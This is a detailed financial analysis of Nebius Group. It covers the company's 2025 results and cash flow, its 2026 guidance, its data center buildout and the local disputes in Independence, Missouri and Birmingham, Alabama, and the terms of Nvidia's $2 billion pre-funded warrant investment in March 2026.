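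That quarter fell short of one forecast and beat another. Parameter, a financial news site, called it a miss against an average forecast of $247.5 million. AP's *Nebius Group* (2026) called it a beat, using a smaller survey of four analysts who had expected $224.9 million. The adjusted loss was 69 cents a share, worse than the 44 cents AP's analysts had expected.

Nebius lost $249.6 million in the fourth quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. Depreciation and amortization, mostly of equipment, came to $180.7 million, or 79% of revenue. Sales and administration cost another $159.9 million.

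Before those equipment costs, the group's results improved. Adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization with some further adjustments, was $15 million in the quarter, compared with negative $63.9 million a year earlier. But this measure excludes depreciation, which is the main cost for a company that spends most of its money on chips.

For the full year, Nebius reported a net profit of $101.7 million despite an operating loss of $596.2 million. The profit came from a $598.9 million write-up of its stakes in other companies and $72.7 million from the discontinued operations of Toloka, a data-labeling business it no longer controlled. Without the write-up, its continuing businesses would have lost about $570 million.

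The write-up brought in no cash, though Nebius could later raise some from the stakes. Its accounts valued the stakes at $836.6 million at the end of 2025. In February, Nave put Nebius's share of ClickHouse at 25%, and Alonso cited reports that a recent funding round had valued ClickHouse at about $15 billion. On those figures, the ClickHouse stake alone was worth about $3.75 billion.

Capital expenditure for the year was $4.07 billion. About half of it fell in the fourth quarter, as Nebius built for its new customers.

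### Positive cash flow at a loss-making company

Nebius's operations lost money in 2025 but generated $401.9 million in net cash. The fourth-quarter figure was $834.3 million. Profit and cash flow can differ this widely because accountants record revenue when a company delivers a service and spread the cost of equipment over the period the company uses it, while the cash is often paid or received at other times.

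The cash-flow statement starts with the profit or loss and adjusts it for these differences.

| In millions of dollars | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or loss from continuing businesses | −249.6 | 29.0 |
| Remove gains from revalued stakes | −1.5 | −598.9 |
| Add back depreciation and amortization | 180.7 | 404.0 |
| Increase in customer prepayments (deferred revenue) | 1,566.5 | 1,565.8 |
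| Increase in unpaid customer bills | −632.8 | −714.6 |
| Other items | −29.0 | −283.4 |
| Cash flow from operations | 834.3 | 401.9 |

Depreciation reduces profit but uses no cash, because Nebius paid for the chips when it bought them. Adding depreciation back did not cover the quarter's loss, so it was the prepayments that made operating cash flow positive. Alonso said the quarter's operating cash flow consisted mainly of "upfront payments from our long-term agreements". The timing also suggests that the prepayments came from Microsoft and Meta, since deferred revenue had barely changed in the first nine months of the year and then rose by almost $1.6 billion after Nebius signed the two contracts.

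Nebius had not received all of that increase in cash. Unpaid customer bills grew by $632.8 million in the quarter, nearly three times the quarter's revenue, and much of this was presumably for service billed in advance. Subtracting the full $632.8 million from the prepayments leaves about $930 million, which is probably closer to the cash that customers paid ahead.

Without the prepayments, operations would have used about $450 million of cash during the year if all of the new unpaid bills were for prepayments, and about $1.16 billion if none were.

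Customers pay advances early in a contract, so Nebius collects no further cash when it provides the prepaid service. At the end of 2025, more than four-fifths of the prepaid service was due more than a year later. To keep its cash flow at this level, Nebius would need further advances or much more revenue from capacity already in use.

Operating cash flow also excludes spending on chips and buildings, which came to more than $4 billion for the year. The $401.9 million of operating cash flow covered about a tenth of that, and money from investors covered most of the rest. Nebius ended the year with $3.7 billion in cash.

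### The guidance of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, four weeks before the Nvidia deal, Nebius published these results and its expectations for the year.

| | 2025 result | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $529.8 million | $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion |
| ARR at the end of the year | $1.25 billion | $7 billion to $9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $4.07 billion | $16 billion to $20 billion |

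The company had some grounds for confidence. Its ARR at the end of 2025 was above its latest forecast of $900 million to $1.1 billion, according to Saifutdinova, and well above the range it had given in December 2024. Volozh said Nebius had sold all its capacity in the previous two quarters and had none left for the current one. New customers were signing contracts 50% longer on average, and prices had held up even for older GPUs.

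The ARR target was far above the revenue target because most of the new capacity was due in the second half of 2026. The Microsoft and Meta contracts would together bring in about $4.1 billion a year once Nebius had delivered everything. To reach even the low end of the ARR target, Nebius would still need about $2.9 billion a year from other customers, more than twice its entire ARR at the end of 2025.

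Nebius still expected an operating loss for 2026, though it forecast adjusted EBITDA of about 40% of revenue. It was about to spread the cost of its equipment over five years instead of four, so a $100 chip would add $20 a year to expenses rather than $25. This would reduce reported losses in the early years but save no cash. Alonso said the change matched what the company saw in the market and in its customers' commitments.

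Nave said Nebius spent less than 1% on securing power, about 20% on building data centers, and almost all of the rest on GPUs and their installation. At those proportions, GPUs would take roughly $13 billion to $16 billion of the 2026 budget. The company preferred to have sites ready, or nearly ready, before it ordered the chips, because by then it could see what customers would pay.

The $3.7 billion in cash would not have lasted three months at the planned rate of spending. Alonso said Nebius already had about 60% of the capital it needed, or $9.6 billion to $12 billion, counting cash, existing operations and commitments. To reach that total, even if it spent all its cash, Nebius would need another $6 billion to $8 billion from its operations, mostly from further customer prepayments. Operations had produced $0.4 billion in 2025. Most of the 60% was therefore money that Nebius expected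 to receive if it delivered its contracts on time.

For the rest, Nave and Alonso pointed to loans secured on assets, ordinary corporate debt, share sales and Nebius's stakes in other companies. Nave stressed that Nebius had no corporate debt and no loans against its chips or contracts. He was evidently not counting the convertible notes, which made up nearly all of the $4.1 billion of debt on its balance sheet.

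Between $6.4 billion and $8 billion of the budget was unfunded. The following month, Nebius raised $2 billion from Nvidia and $4.3 billion from new convertible notes, a total of $6.3 billion, which was almost enough to cover the lower figure.

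## The data centers, from Finland to Missouri

When Nvidia invested in March 2026, Nebius had secured more than 2 gigawatts of electricity but was using about 170 megawatts to run chips. Its largest site, in Independence, Missouri, was freshly cleared land. The city had approved $6.26 billion in tax breaks for the site nine days before the Nvidia deal.

### From leased space to whole campuses

Nebius has kept upgrading the data center in Mäntsälä, Finland, that it retained in the Yandex split. Nebius says the site has Europe's first working installation of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs.

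Outside Mäntsälä, Finland, Nebius started by leasing space in other companies' data centers. In September 2024 it announced a GPU cluster in an Equinix data center in Paris. Two months later it announced its first American cluster, with 5 megawatts of capacity, at the Patmos data center in Kansas City, Missouri. It added leased space in Iceland in 2025. Nebius reported that Mäntsälä was the only data center it owned that operated throughout that year.

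Leasing suited a young company with few customers, because the landlord had already paid for the building and the power connection. It works less well for orders from hyperscalers, since few landlords are likely to have hundreds of megawatts of unused capacity. In March 2025 Nebius announced a purpose-built campus of up to 300 megawatts in Vineland, New Jersey, 60 times the initial capacity of its Kansas City site. Six months later it signed the Microsoft contract for capacity in Vineland.

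The chips in a data center cost several times as much as the site, and Nebius has to buy them whether it owns or leases the site. In Independence, the land, site work and buildings should cost about $6.6 billion for a campus that will draw about 800 megawatts. That is roughly $8 million per megawatt, or four to five months of revenue at the medium-term prices Volozh quoted in August 2026. An owner avoids paying a landlord's profit and can design the building around its own equipment, but is left with the building if customers don't come.

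In February 2026 Volozh announced nine new data centers and said contracted power had passed 2 gigawatts, according to MarketBeat. He also raised the year-end target from 2.5 gigawatts to more than 3. The company planned to have 16 locations worldwide by late 2026, including sites in Minnesota and Oklahoma, according to Parameter's *Nebius Group NBIS stock jumps as Missouri greenlights major AI data center*.

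The table gives the main sites as they stood in March 2026. The bottom row also covers sites that are not listed.

| Site | Type of site | Planned capacity | Contracted | Connected | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntsälä, Finland | Owned | Room for 15,000 GPUs in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, France | Leased space | One cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Leased space | 5 MW at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
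| Iceland | Leased space | One cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Purpose-built campus | Up to 300 MW | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Birmingham, Alabama | Planned campus on land another company bought | 300 MW | Presumably | No | No |
| Béthune, France | Planned campus | 240 MW | Presumably | No | No |
| Independence, Missouri | Planned campus on land Nebius bought | 800 MW, or 1.2 GW with reserves | Yes | No | No |
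| All sites | | | More than 2 GW | At least 170 MW | About 170 MW |

The last four sites in the list add up to about 2 gigawatts if Independence counts at its full 1.2 gigawatts, so they may make up nearly all of the contracted total. Of the four, only Vineland had any capacity in use.

### The reports of gigawatt-scale sites

By contrast, The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026) stated that Nebius "already operates multiple gigawatt-scale AI factories in the US", including one in Kansas City.

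Nebius had about 170 megawatts of active power across all its sites at the end of 2025, Parameter reported. That beat its target of 100 megawatts, but it was about a sixth of a gigawatt, so no single site could have been running at gigawatt scale. Nebius broke ground in Independence, Missouri, in May 2026 and called the campus its first gigawatt-scale project in the United States (Nebius, 2026).

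A gigawatt site in Kansas City would also have been larger than all of Missouri's data centers combined, which came to around 340 megawatts in September 2026, according to *Missouri's data center power demand is set to grow 20-fold* (Higginbotham and Sergent, 2026). The Next Web had probably mixed up sites Nebius had announced with sites it was running.

According to the same article, power was expected to reach Independence in the second half of 2026, but the city does not expect the first part of the campus's power plant until October 2027.

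### Land and power in Independence

Independence is a city of about 120,000 people in the Kansas City area. KSHB, a local television station, reported that changing shopping habits have left the city with empty big-box stores and a shrinking tax base, and that the search for new revenue drove the council's decision on the data center.

Nebius bought about 400 acres in a business park from private owners. The city had already zoned the land for industry, and its rules allow data centers there, according to the City of Independence's *Data Center FAQs*. Nebius therefore needed no rezoning, and city staff could handle the site plans and building permits. The council's main decisions were about electricity and taxes.

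The Beacon (2026) found in planning documents that the first phase of the campus needs 225 megawatts and the expansion needs 800. The city estimated that 800 megawatts could power about 400,000 homes. A Nebius spokesperson told KCUR, Kansas City's public radio station, that total capacity could reach 1.2 gigawatts including reserves (*Independence gives billions in tax breaks for a massive data center*, 2026). That figure, which most headlines use, is 50% more than the 800 megawatts the campus is expected to use.

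A private firm, Independence Power Partners, will supply that power from a new plant on the site of the city's retired Blue Valley power station. It plans to finish the first 250 megawatts of capacity by October 2027 and to expand to about 1,100 megawatts by December 2029. Unless the city's utility finds power elsewhere, most of the campus will have to wait for the expansion. Nebius is also considering generating 200 megawatts on the campus.

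The city designed the power agreements to protect other customers from the cost. Nebius pays the full cost of its electricity in advance, and the city and its utility take on no debt. The city can also renegotiate or cancel the plant's second phase if costs exceed projections, which leaves Nebius less certain of getting the other 550 megawatts it needs.

### The tax agreement

Independence will hold legal title to the Nebius campus until the end of 2046 under a Missouri law known as Chapter 100, which lets a city take title to a company's property and equipment. Cities pay no tax on what they own, so the company pays an agreed sum instead, called a payment in lieu of taxes.

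The agreement removes 90% of the tax on up to $150.6 billion of property and equipment over 20 years. The city's lawyers compared three outcomes.

| Outcome over 20 years | Total paid to schools, the city and other local bodies |
|---|---|
| Nebius builds the full campus with the tax break | $651.5 million |
| Nebius builds the full campus without it | $6.9 billion |
| The land stays undeveloped | Less than $55,000 |

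Supporters compared the first outcome with the last, and opponents compared it with the second. The Independence School District, which expects $463.4 million of the payments, endorsed the project. The city government gets little of that money, but officials estimated that its share of the data center's utility bills could add $30 million a year to its general fund, which had a balance of just under $85 million.

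Only $6.6 billion of the $150.6 billion is for the campus's land and buildings. The rest is for equipment bought over two decades. Since construction takes three to five years, much of the later spending must be for replacing old chips.

The contracts require Nebius to invest only a tenth of the maximum, with $11.9 billion of equipment due by September 2030 and $3.1 billion of buildings and land due a year later. If Nebius invests less, its payments rise in proportion to the shortfall. It owes the full tax if construction stops for 90 days in a row or operations stop for 180. If Nebius met only the minimum, it would pay much less than the projected $651.5 million because it would have less property to tax.

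Several residents asked for a smaller discount. One suggested 75%, the rate in a Google-backed project in Kansas City that runs for 25 years. David Martin, a lawyer advising the city, replied that Nebius would pay about 3.5% more under its own deal than under a Google-style one.

The larger discount can bring in more money because it ends five years sooner. If the full tax is $100 a year, a 90% discount for 20 years brings in $200, and five more years at the full rate bring in $500, for a total of $700. A 75% discount for all 25 years brings in $625. Over the first 20 years, however, the 75% discount brings in $500, two and a half times as much as the 90% discount. Martin's comparison presumably depends on Nebius staying after 2046 and paying the full rate.

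The mayor, Rory Rowland, asked whether the project could go ahead without the tax break. Nebius replied through its local attorney that projects like this borrow heavily against future earnings and that "taxes cannot be financed". It said that without the tax break the project was unlikely to proceed at the same scale, if at all. Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that studies business incentives, told the council that nobody had shown a need to give up nearly all of the tax. It suggested a smaller or shorter discount that depended on performance.

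Nobody outside Nebius can check its answer, but the figures give some reason to doubt it. The tax break averages about $313 million a year. At the medium-term prices of August 2026, 800 active megawatts would bring in at least $16 billion a year, so the saving would be about 2% of revenue. The saving would matter more if prices fell or the site filled slowly. Crews were clearing the land before the vote, which suggests that Nebius expected to win it.

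### Objections, elections and lawsuits

The council approved the tax break by five votes to two on 2 March 2026, after a meeting of more than five and a half hours. Rowland and Brice Stewart, whose district includes the site, voted against it.

More than 45 people had spoken against the project that night. They worried about property values, noise, the nearby river, an eagle nest, and the two elementary schools and ammunition plant a couple of miles away. Critics also pointed out that the contracts guarantee no local hiring. Nebius expects about 130 permanent jobs. It has promised school programs, apprenticeships and equipment for the police and fire departments, but the contracts do not require these.

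Its reply on water is more convincing. The cooling system circulates the same water through sealed pipes. Filling the pipes in four 200-megawatt buildings would take about 5.6 million gallons, a fifth of what the city's water plant produces in a day, and replacing losses would take about 1.1 million gallons a year. These figures don't include the power plant. The city had commissioned a noise study specific to the data center, and Nebius said it had designed the campus to contain sound and light.

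Opponents then tried to put the tax break to a public vote, which required 3,700 signatures. The city rejected the petition because the ordinance had already taken effect, and on 25 March a judge agreed, according to KCUR's *Judge says Independence residents can't force vote on data center tax breaks* (2026). By then the opponents' Facebook group had grown from about 3,000 members to more than 100,000. Many members presumably lived elsewhere, since the petition had just over 2,000 signatures.

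Local voters were angry about Nebius's data center. In April, two council members who had backed it lost their elections. One of the winners, King, had also supported it, and he told KCUR (2026) that his job now was to hold Nebius to its contract. Only one of the new council members had opposed the project outright.

On 1 September voters in one district removed a third supporter, John Perkins, with 68% in favor of the recall. About 1,650 people voted, according to KCUR's *Independence’s AI data center decision cost another council member his seat* (2026). It was the first recall of a council member in the city's history.

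Nebius broke ground on 12 May, and the council's later restrictions applied only to other projects. In July the council paused new data centers for 180 days, according to Palmer's *‘A good start’* (2026). In October it voted 6–0 to require council approval for any data center above 5 megawatts. The rule does not affect Nebius, according to a local television report quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Independence Passes Data Center Crackdown* (2026).

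The remaining threat to the project was a lawsuit that a residents' group filed in August to stop construction (Weakley, 2026, *Independence Guard Alliance files lawsuit to halt construction of Independence data center*). A judge set a hearing for 22 October on the group's request for a temporary halt and the defendants' request to dismiss the case (Peters, 2026, *Hearing set for October 22 on temporary restraining order*).

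### The dispute in Birmingham

In Birmingham, Alabama, residents are challenging the building permits. Nebius applied for a permit on 29 January 2026 to turn a former bank operations center into a computing campus, according to Yellowhammer News' *Permit filed for multibillion-dollar, 75-acre data center in Birmingham*. A separate real estate company had bought the roughly 80-acre site in October 2025, according to BirminghamWatch's *New legal filing suggests Birmingham helped developers evade data center moratorium* (2026).

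The site is in a mixed-use area with homes and a school. The city paused new data centers in March and passed rules for them in June, but it contends that neither applies to Nebius because of when it issued the permits, WBHM (2026) reported. The city issued a demolition permit in January but did not issue permits for the first phases of construction until April, after the pause began, according to The Bama Buzz's *$40 million in new building permits for Birmingham data center*.

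Two residents, Robert Sansome and John Hilley, argue that the city broke its own zoning rules. On 10 July a judge let their request to halt construction go to a hearing, treating the zoning decision as a question of law (Crayton 2026, *Order*). After two days of testimony, the court postponed the rest of the hearing until August (WBHM 2026, *Court hearing in case challenging Birmingham data center to resume next month*). Other homeowners have filed a class action against Nebius and the city.

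### What limits the speed of construction

Power and permits can take years, far longer than installing the chips.

The power supply limits how quickly Nebius can develop its Independence site. The company broke ground 17 months before the first part of the power plant is due and more than three and a half years before the expansion. Building a plant gets around a shortage of grid power, but it requires equipment, permits and construction crews that other developers also want. Fifty planned data centers would raise Missouri's total from around 340 megawatts to more than 7,400, according to Higginbotham and Sergent.

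Equipment can also delay a site that already has power, since one late delivery can leave the rest of the equipment idle. Nebius listed access to power and equipment supply among the risks to its plans in its first-quarter 2026 results.

Independence had approved industrial use of the land before Nebius arrived, so most of the dispute there was over taxes. In Birmingham, the plaintiffs dispute whether zoning allows a data center on the site, and a ruling against the permits could stop the project after Nebius has paid for much of it.

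### The sites Nebius added after March 2026

Nebius kept adding sites after the Nvidia deal. It plans a 310-megawatt campus on about 100 acres in Lappeenranta, in southeastern Finland, with up to 700 construction jobs and around 100 permanent ones. In February, it had already announced a 240-megawatt site in Béthune, near Lille, that would be among the largest data centers in Europe.

In May, Nebius secured a Pennsylvania site of up to 1.2 gigawatts, which it will own. The site is more than twice the size of those two sites combined. Added to the 2 gigawatts Nebius had in February, it was enough on its own to pass the year-end target of 3 gigawatts.

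Nebius still leases data center space, which remains the quicker way to get small amounts of capacity. In August 2026 it leased 22 megawatts in a data center outside Tallinn, Estonia, and rented space in Wales from the developer Vantage, according to ServerNews' *Nebius наращивает мощности в Европе, строя и арендуя дата-центры* (2026).

That month Nebius also described a new arrangement in which partners pay for, build and run the data centers, while Nebius supplies the software and the customers. Management said this could let the company add capacity from 2027 using little of its own capital. Nebius would give up some control over the sites, and presumably part of the revenue.

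In August, Nebius was targeting 5 gigawatts of contracted power by the end of 2026, up from a target of 3 gigawatts in February. It still forecast no more than 1 gigawatt of connected power, and in November it reported delays at sites it was already building.

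## The terms of Nvidia's investment in March 2026

On 11 March 2026 Nvidia paid Nebius about $2 billion for a warrant for 21,065,936 Class A shares, or $94.94 a share. The companies also announced a partnership to help Nebius install more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment by the end of 2030. Unlike the share deal, which was a binding purchase, the partnership is mostly a statement of plans. Neither company announced a chip order or a guaranteed supply of chips.

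### The purchase agreement

Nebius summarized the agreement in a filing with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission on the day the companies signed it. The filing included a joint press release but not the agreement or the warrant, so it leaves out some of the conditions.

At $94.94 each, the shares cost $1,999,999,964 in total, and one more would have taken the total past $2 billion. As with its first stake in December 2024, Nvidia evidently chose a round sum and bought as many whole shares as that sum would cover.

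Nebius received the money quickly. The press release said that Nvidia "will invest", but Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Nebius, announced the same day that Nvidia "has invested". The full $2 billion appears in Nebius's cash-flow statement for the quarter.

Nebius said it intended to spend the money on its cloud platform and on data centers built on undeveloped land, as in Independence. The summary includes no requirement that Nebius spend it on Nvidia's products, though chips are most of what Nebius buys.

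### How a pre-funded warrant works

A warrant is a right to buy shares from a company at a fixed price, called the exercise price. With a pre-funded warrant, the investor pays almost the whole cost at the start and a token amount later. Nvidia's exercise price is $0.0001 a share, so buying all 21 million shares would cost it another $2,106.59.

If Nvidia wants one million of the shares, it notifies Nebius and pays $100. Nebius then delivers one million Class A shares, which Nvidia can vote and, subject to securities law, sell. The warrant still covers the other 20,065,936 shares and expires only when Nvidia has received all of them.

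Nvidia does not own the 21 million shares until it exercises the warrant. A warrant normally carries no votes, and the shares under it do not yet count as outstanding, so other shareholders' percentages stay the same until then. But an investor valuing Nebius shares should already count Nvidia's, because Nvidia has paid for them and would give up $2 billion of value by never exercising the warrant.

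Nebius can deliver newly issued shares or treasury shares. Both options affect other shareholders equally, since each adds 21 million outstanding shares. If Nebius uses treasury shares, Nvidia could receive some that Nebius accepted from the buyers of Yandex's Russian business at an average value of about $14 per share.

Unlike a pre-funded warrant, an ordinary warrant usually has an exercise price near or above the market price. The investor pays a small amount for the right to buy a share and decides later whether to pay the exercise price. The table compares the profit or loss per share for three investors. One buys a share at $94.94, one buys a pre-funded warrant at the same total price, and one pays a hypothetical $20 for an ordinary warrant with an exercise price of $94.94.

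| Later share price | Share | Pre-funded warrant | Ordinary warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60.00 | −$34.94 | −$34.94 | −$20.00 |
| $94.94 | $0 | $0 | −$20.00 |
| $150.00 | +$55.06 | +$55.06 | +$35.06 |

If the price falls to $60, the holder of the ordinary warrant doesn't exercise it and loses only the $20. Nvidia, by contrast, gains and loses as much as it would with shares, giving up mainly the voting rights.

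The difference also matters to Nebius. Ordinary warrants over 21 million shares, sold at $20 each, would have raised about $421 million at the start. Nebius would have received a further $2 billion only if its share price later rose above $94.94. It planned to spend at least $16 billion that year, so it could not wait to see whether the price would rise.

### Why the companies may have used a warrant

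Nebius gave no reason in the filing for selling a warrant instead of shares. It had sold treasury shares directly to Nvidia and other investors in December 2024, so speed is not a convincing explanation. Nvidia does not always invest through warrants either. It bought ordinary shares when it invested the same amount in CoreWeave in January 2026.

A warrant lets an investor pay now and become a large shareholder later. American merger law can require a company to notify the authorities and wait before it buys a large block of voting shares, but the buyer of a warrant normally has to do this only before exercising the warrant. The companies may have wanted Nebius to have the cash before any such review, but this is an inference, and Nebius did not mention a merger review in its summary.

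Nebius may also have preferred not to give its main chip supplier a large share of the vote immediately. That would fit the six-month wait Nvidia later disclosed, though again neither filing gives this as a reason.

### When Nvidia could exercise and sell

The two companies' filings appear to conflict on when Nvidia could obtain shares under the warrant. In March, Nebius wrote that Nvidia could exercise the warrant at any time from the issue date, "subject to certain conditions" that it did not list. The only six-month limit Nebius described barred Nvidia from selling, pledging or otherwise disposing of the warrant or the shares under it without Nebius's written consent. That limit did not apply to the 1.19 million shares Nvidia had owned since December 2024.

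On 20 July Nvidia filed a Schedule 13G, the form for investors who own more than 5% of a class of a company's shares and do not seek control of the company. In it, Nvidia stated that it could not exercise the warrant before 11 September 2026, according to Arkolith's *Nvidia's Nebius Stake Turns on Warrant Clock*. That date is exactly six months after the issue date, so the limits on exercising and on selling ended on the same day.

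The date of the July filing suggests that the wait was part of the deal from the start. American disclosure rules treat an investor as owning any shares it can acquire within 60 days, and 13 July was 60 days before 11 September. An investor of this kind then has five business days to file, so the deadline was 20 July.

If Nvidia could have exercised the warrant in March, it would have counted as the owner of the shares immediately and had to report them that month. The six-month wait was therefore probably one of the conditions that Nebius left out of its summary. The companies could have added the wait later, but then its match with the 60-day rule would be a coincidence.

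Some investors seem to have mistaken the July filing for a new purchase. Tolomia (2026) reported for the business news site Quartz that Nebius shares rose 3% in after-hours trading that Monday and were up 7% before the market opened on Tuesday. Nvidia had disclosed a stake of 22,256,412 shares, or 9.3%, which is exactly the 21,065,936 shares under the warrant plus the 1,190,476 it had bought in December 2024. Apart from the warrant, Nvidia had evidently neither bought nor sold any Nebius shares since then.

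### What Nvidia did after September 2026

Nvidia's quarterly list of shareholdings, the Form 13F, greatly understates its stake in Nebius because it leaves out the warrant. TechSpot, a technology news site, pointed out that the list for the end of June showed only $329 million of Nebius shares, which made the holding look minor. That figure covers the 1.19 million older shares at about $276 each. At the same price, the shares under the warrant were worth about $5.8 billion, almost three times the $2 billion Nvidia had paid.

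If Nvidia had exercised the whole warrant as soon as it could and kept the shares, its next list of holdings would have shown 22.3 million Nebius shares instead of 1.2 million. *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia's Largest Holding* (Beren, 2026) reports that Nvidia filed that list on 16 November, with its holdings as of 30 September. SpaceX and Intel made up about 81% of the total by value, which leaves roughly $9.3 billion for everything else. All 22.3 million Nebius shares could fit within that amount, but the totals do not show whether Nvidia exercised the warrant.

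If Nvidia hasn't exercised the warrant, that would be little evidence of its confidence in Nebius. The warrant doesn't expire, and Nvidia loses nothing by waiting unless it wants to vote the shares or sell them on Nasdaq. Exercising the warrant wouldn't mean much by itself either, since Nvidia could keep the shares for years afterwards.

### The four areas of cooperation

The press release describes a partnership in four areas, all of them close to work Nebius already does with Nvidia's equipment.

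The first is the design of "AI factories", Nvidia's name for large data centers built for AI. Nebius gets access to Nvidia's design material and can have its own designs reviewed. It also gets early samples of new systems and help with "bring-up", which means getting new hardware to run for the first time. This could save Nebius a good deal of money, because a cooling or wiring mistake that delays a site also delays the revenue from all the chips meant for it.

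The companies will also work together on software for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) and for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). Nvidia contributes its latest software, along with models and code libraries adapted to its chips. Nebius could use these in Token Factory, which charges by the token, so software that produces more tokens per chip raises the revenue from equipment Nebius has already bought.

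Under the partnership, Nebius will be an early adopter of several generations of Nvidia products. The press release lists the Rubin platform, which was Nvidia's next generation of AI chips at the time, Vera central processors and BlueField storage systems. Early access helps a neocloud because the newest chips attract customers with the largest budgets. But SpaceX, another customer in which Nvidia owns shares, also plans to install Vera Rubin systems and expects its first deliveries in the first half of 2027, as Beren noted.

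The remaining area is fleet management. Nebius will use Nvidia's tools to monitor the health of its GPUs and follow Nvidia's software recommendations. A single failure can interrupt a training job that runs on thousands of GPUs, so catching failing chips early keeps more of the cluster running and generating revenue.

### What the companies promised and what they intend

The share purchase gives each company specific obligations. The rest of the announcement describes help, plans and a goal, but gives no amounts or deadlines for either company's part in the work.

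| Part of the deal | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's payment of about $2 billion | Paid in March 2026 |
| Nebius's delivery of up to 21,065,936 shares | Binding when Nvidia exercises the warrant |
| No sale of the warrant or its shares for six months | Binding on Nvidia unless Nebius consented |
| Spending the money on the cloud platform and data centers | Nebius's stated intention |
| Cooperation on design, inference software and monitoring | Announced as terms of the partnership, with no amounts or dates |
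| Early adoption of new chips | Nvidia "will support" it, with no quantities, prices or delivery dates |
| More than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030 | A goal, with no stated penalty for missing it |

Nebius did not announce a commitment to buy a particular number of chips, and Nvidia did not announce a commitment to reserve any. The published documents also do not commit Nvidia to renting capacity from Nebius or investing again, give it a seat on Nebius's board, or stop Nebius from buying chips from Nvidia's competitors. The companies may have agreed to some of these terms privately or in separate purchase orders.

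The Microsoft contract of September 2025 was much more specific than the March announcement, with delivery dates and damages for delays. If Nvidia's chips arrive late, Nebius could have to compensate Microsoft, but the announcement does not entitle Nebius to compensation from Nvidia.

The two companies acknowledged much of this uncertainty in the legal notices at the end of the press release. Nvidia warned that it relies on other companies to manufacture, assemble and test its products. Nebius listed its ability to raise more capital among the risks to its plans.

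Closer cooperation with Nvidia could still improve Nebius's chances of getting scarce chips, because Nvidia has a reason to keep a customer supplied when it owns billions of dollars' worth of that customer's shares. But Nvidia also owns shares in other customers, and it could favor whichever of them had a building and power ready.

### The goal of 5 gigawatts

The press release is vague about what Nebius would have to achieve by the end of 2030. Its headline refers to more than 5 gigawatts "of NVIDIA systems", but its text refers to 5 gigawatts "of capacity". The release's term "deploy" presumably means installing the chips, which would make this a goal for active power.

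On that reading, Nebius had to expand its active power about 29-fold in five years, from about 170 megawatts at the end of 2025, which meant almost doubling it every year. Spread evenly from the day of the announcement, that is more than 80 megawatts a month, so roughly every two months Nebius would have to add as much capacity as it had built by the end of 2025.

The press release makes the starting point sound much higher. It describes Nebius's "ongoing deployment" of Nvidia equipment as including "multiple gigawatt-scale AI factories in the U.S.", which is probably why The Next Web mistakenly reported that such sites were already running.

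Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) compared the 5-gigawatt total with the power used by roughly 3.8 million homes. At the ratio of homes to power that the city of Independence used for its own data center, 5 gigawatts would supply 2.5 million homes. The estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about how much power a home uses.

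Nebius later made progress on securing the electricity needed for the goal. If it keeps to the schedule it gave in August 2026, sites for almost 5 gigawatts will be ready by about early 2030, though it would still have to pay for the chips.

### What $2 billion pays for

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts on the company's earnings call in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $50 billion to $60 billion, of which roughly $35 billion goes to Nvidia. By this widely used estimate, 5 gigawatts would cost $250 billion to $300 billion.

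| Compared with | Amount | Nvidia's $2 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius's planned capital expenditure for 2026, as of February | $16 billion to $20 billion | 10% to 12.5% |
| The part of that plan without identified funding | $6.4 billion to $8 billion | 25% to 31% |
| 5 gigawatts at Huang's price | $250 billion to $300 billion | 0.7% to 0.8% |

The investment equaled five to six and a half weeks of Nebius's planned spending for 2026. It filled at least a quarter of the company's funding gap that year but contributed very little to the 2030 goal. At Huang's price, $2 billion would pay for 33 to 40 megawatts, less than a quarter of the capacity Nebius already had running.

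Nebius's own figures offer a check on the estimate, since Huang's company sells the most expensive part of these data centers. Land and buildings should cost about $8 million per megawatt in Independence, and building data centers takes about a fifth of Nebius's spending. That works out to around $41 billion per gigawatt, or a little over $200 billion for 5 gigawatts. This is a rough calculation from one site, and chip prices will change before 2030. Nvidia's investment would cover about 1% of this total, which is the lower of the two.

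Nebius would also have to spend much more per year after 2026 than it budgeted for 2026. After subtracting the 2026 budget from the total at Huang's price, Nebius would have to spend about $58 billion to $71 billion in each of the following four years. At the lower cost implied by its own figures, it would still have to spend more than $45 billion a year.

Nebius can reduce its costs by leasing buildings or having partners pay for whole data centers, as it proposed in August. Leasing saves little, because the buildings are only about a fifth of the cost. Someone still has to buy the chips, and at Huang's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would receive about $175 billion for equipping all 5 gigawatts.

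## What the 8.3% stake and the share price implied

Nvidia paid $94.94 a share, which valued Nebius at about $24.0 billion, or 45 times its 2025 revenue. Most of that value depended on growth the company had forecast but not yet achieved. Nebius shares rose about 16% when the companies announced the deal, adding almost twice as much to its market value as Nvidia had paid.

### Nvidia's share of Nebius

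News reports and filings give different percentages for Nvidia's stake because they divide by different totals. Bajwa and Sterling reported about 8.3%, which is the 21,065,936 shares under the warrant divided by the 253,016,971 shares Nebius had outstanding at the end of 2025. That total includes Class A and Class B shares but not the 69 million Class A shares the company held in treasury.

The 8.3% figure is the number of warrant shares divided by the number of shares outstanding without them. Once Nebius delivered every share under the warrant, it would have 274,082,907 shares outstanding, and the warrant shares would make up 7.7% of them. Nvidia also owned the 1,190,476 shares it had bought in December 2024, which would bring its stake to 8.1%.

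In July 2026 Nvidia disclosed a stake of 9.3%, although it had bought nothing since March. The disclosure form covers only one class of shares, so Nvidia left out the 33.6 million Class B shares. Nebius had 219,465,088 Class A shares at the end of 2025, and exercising the warrant would raise that to 240,531,024. Nvidia's 22,256,412 shares are 9.25% of that total.

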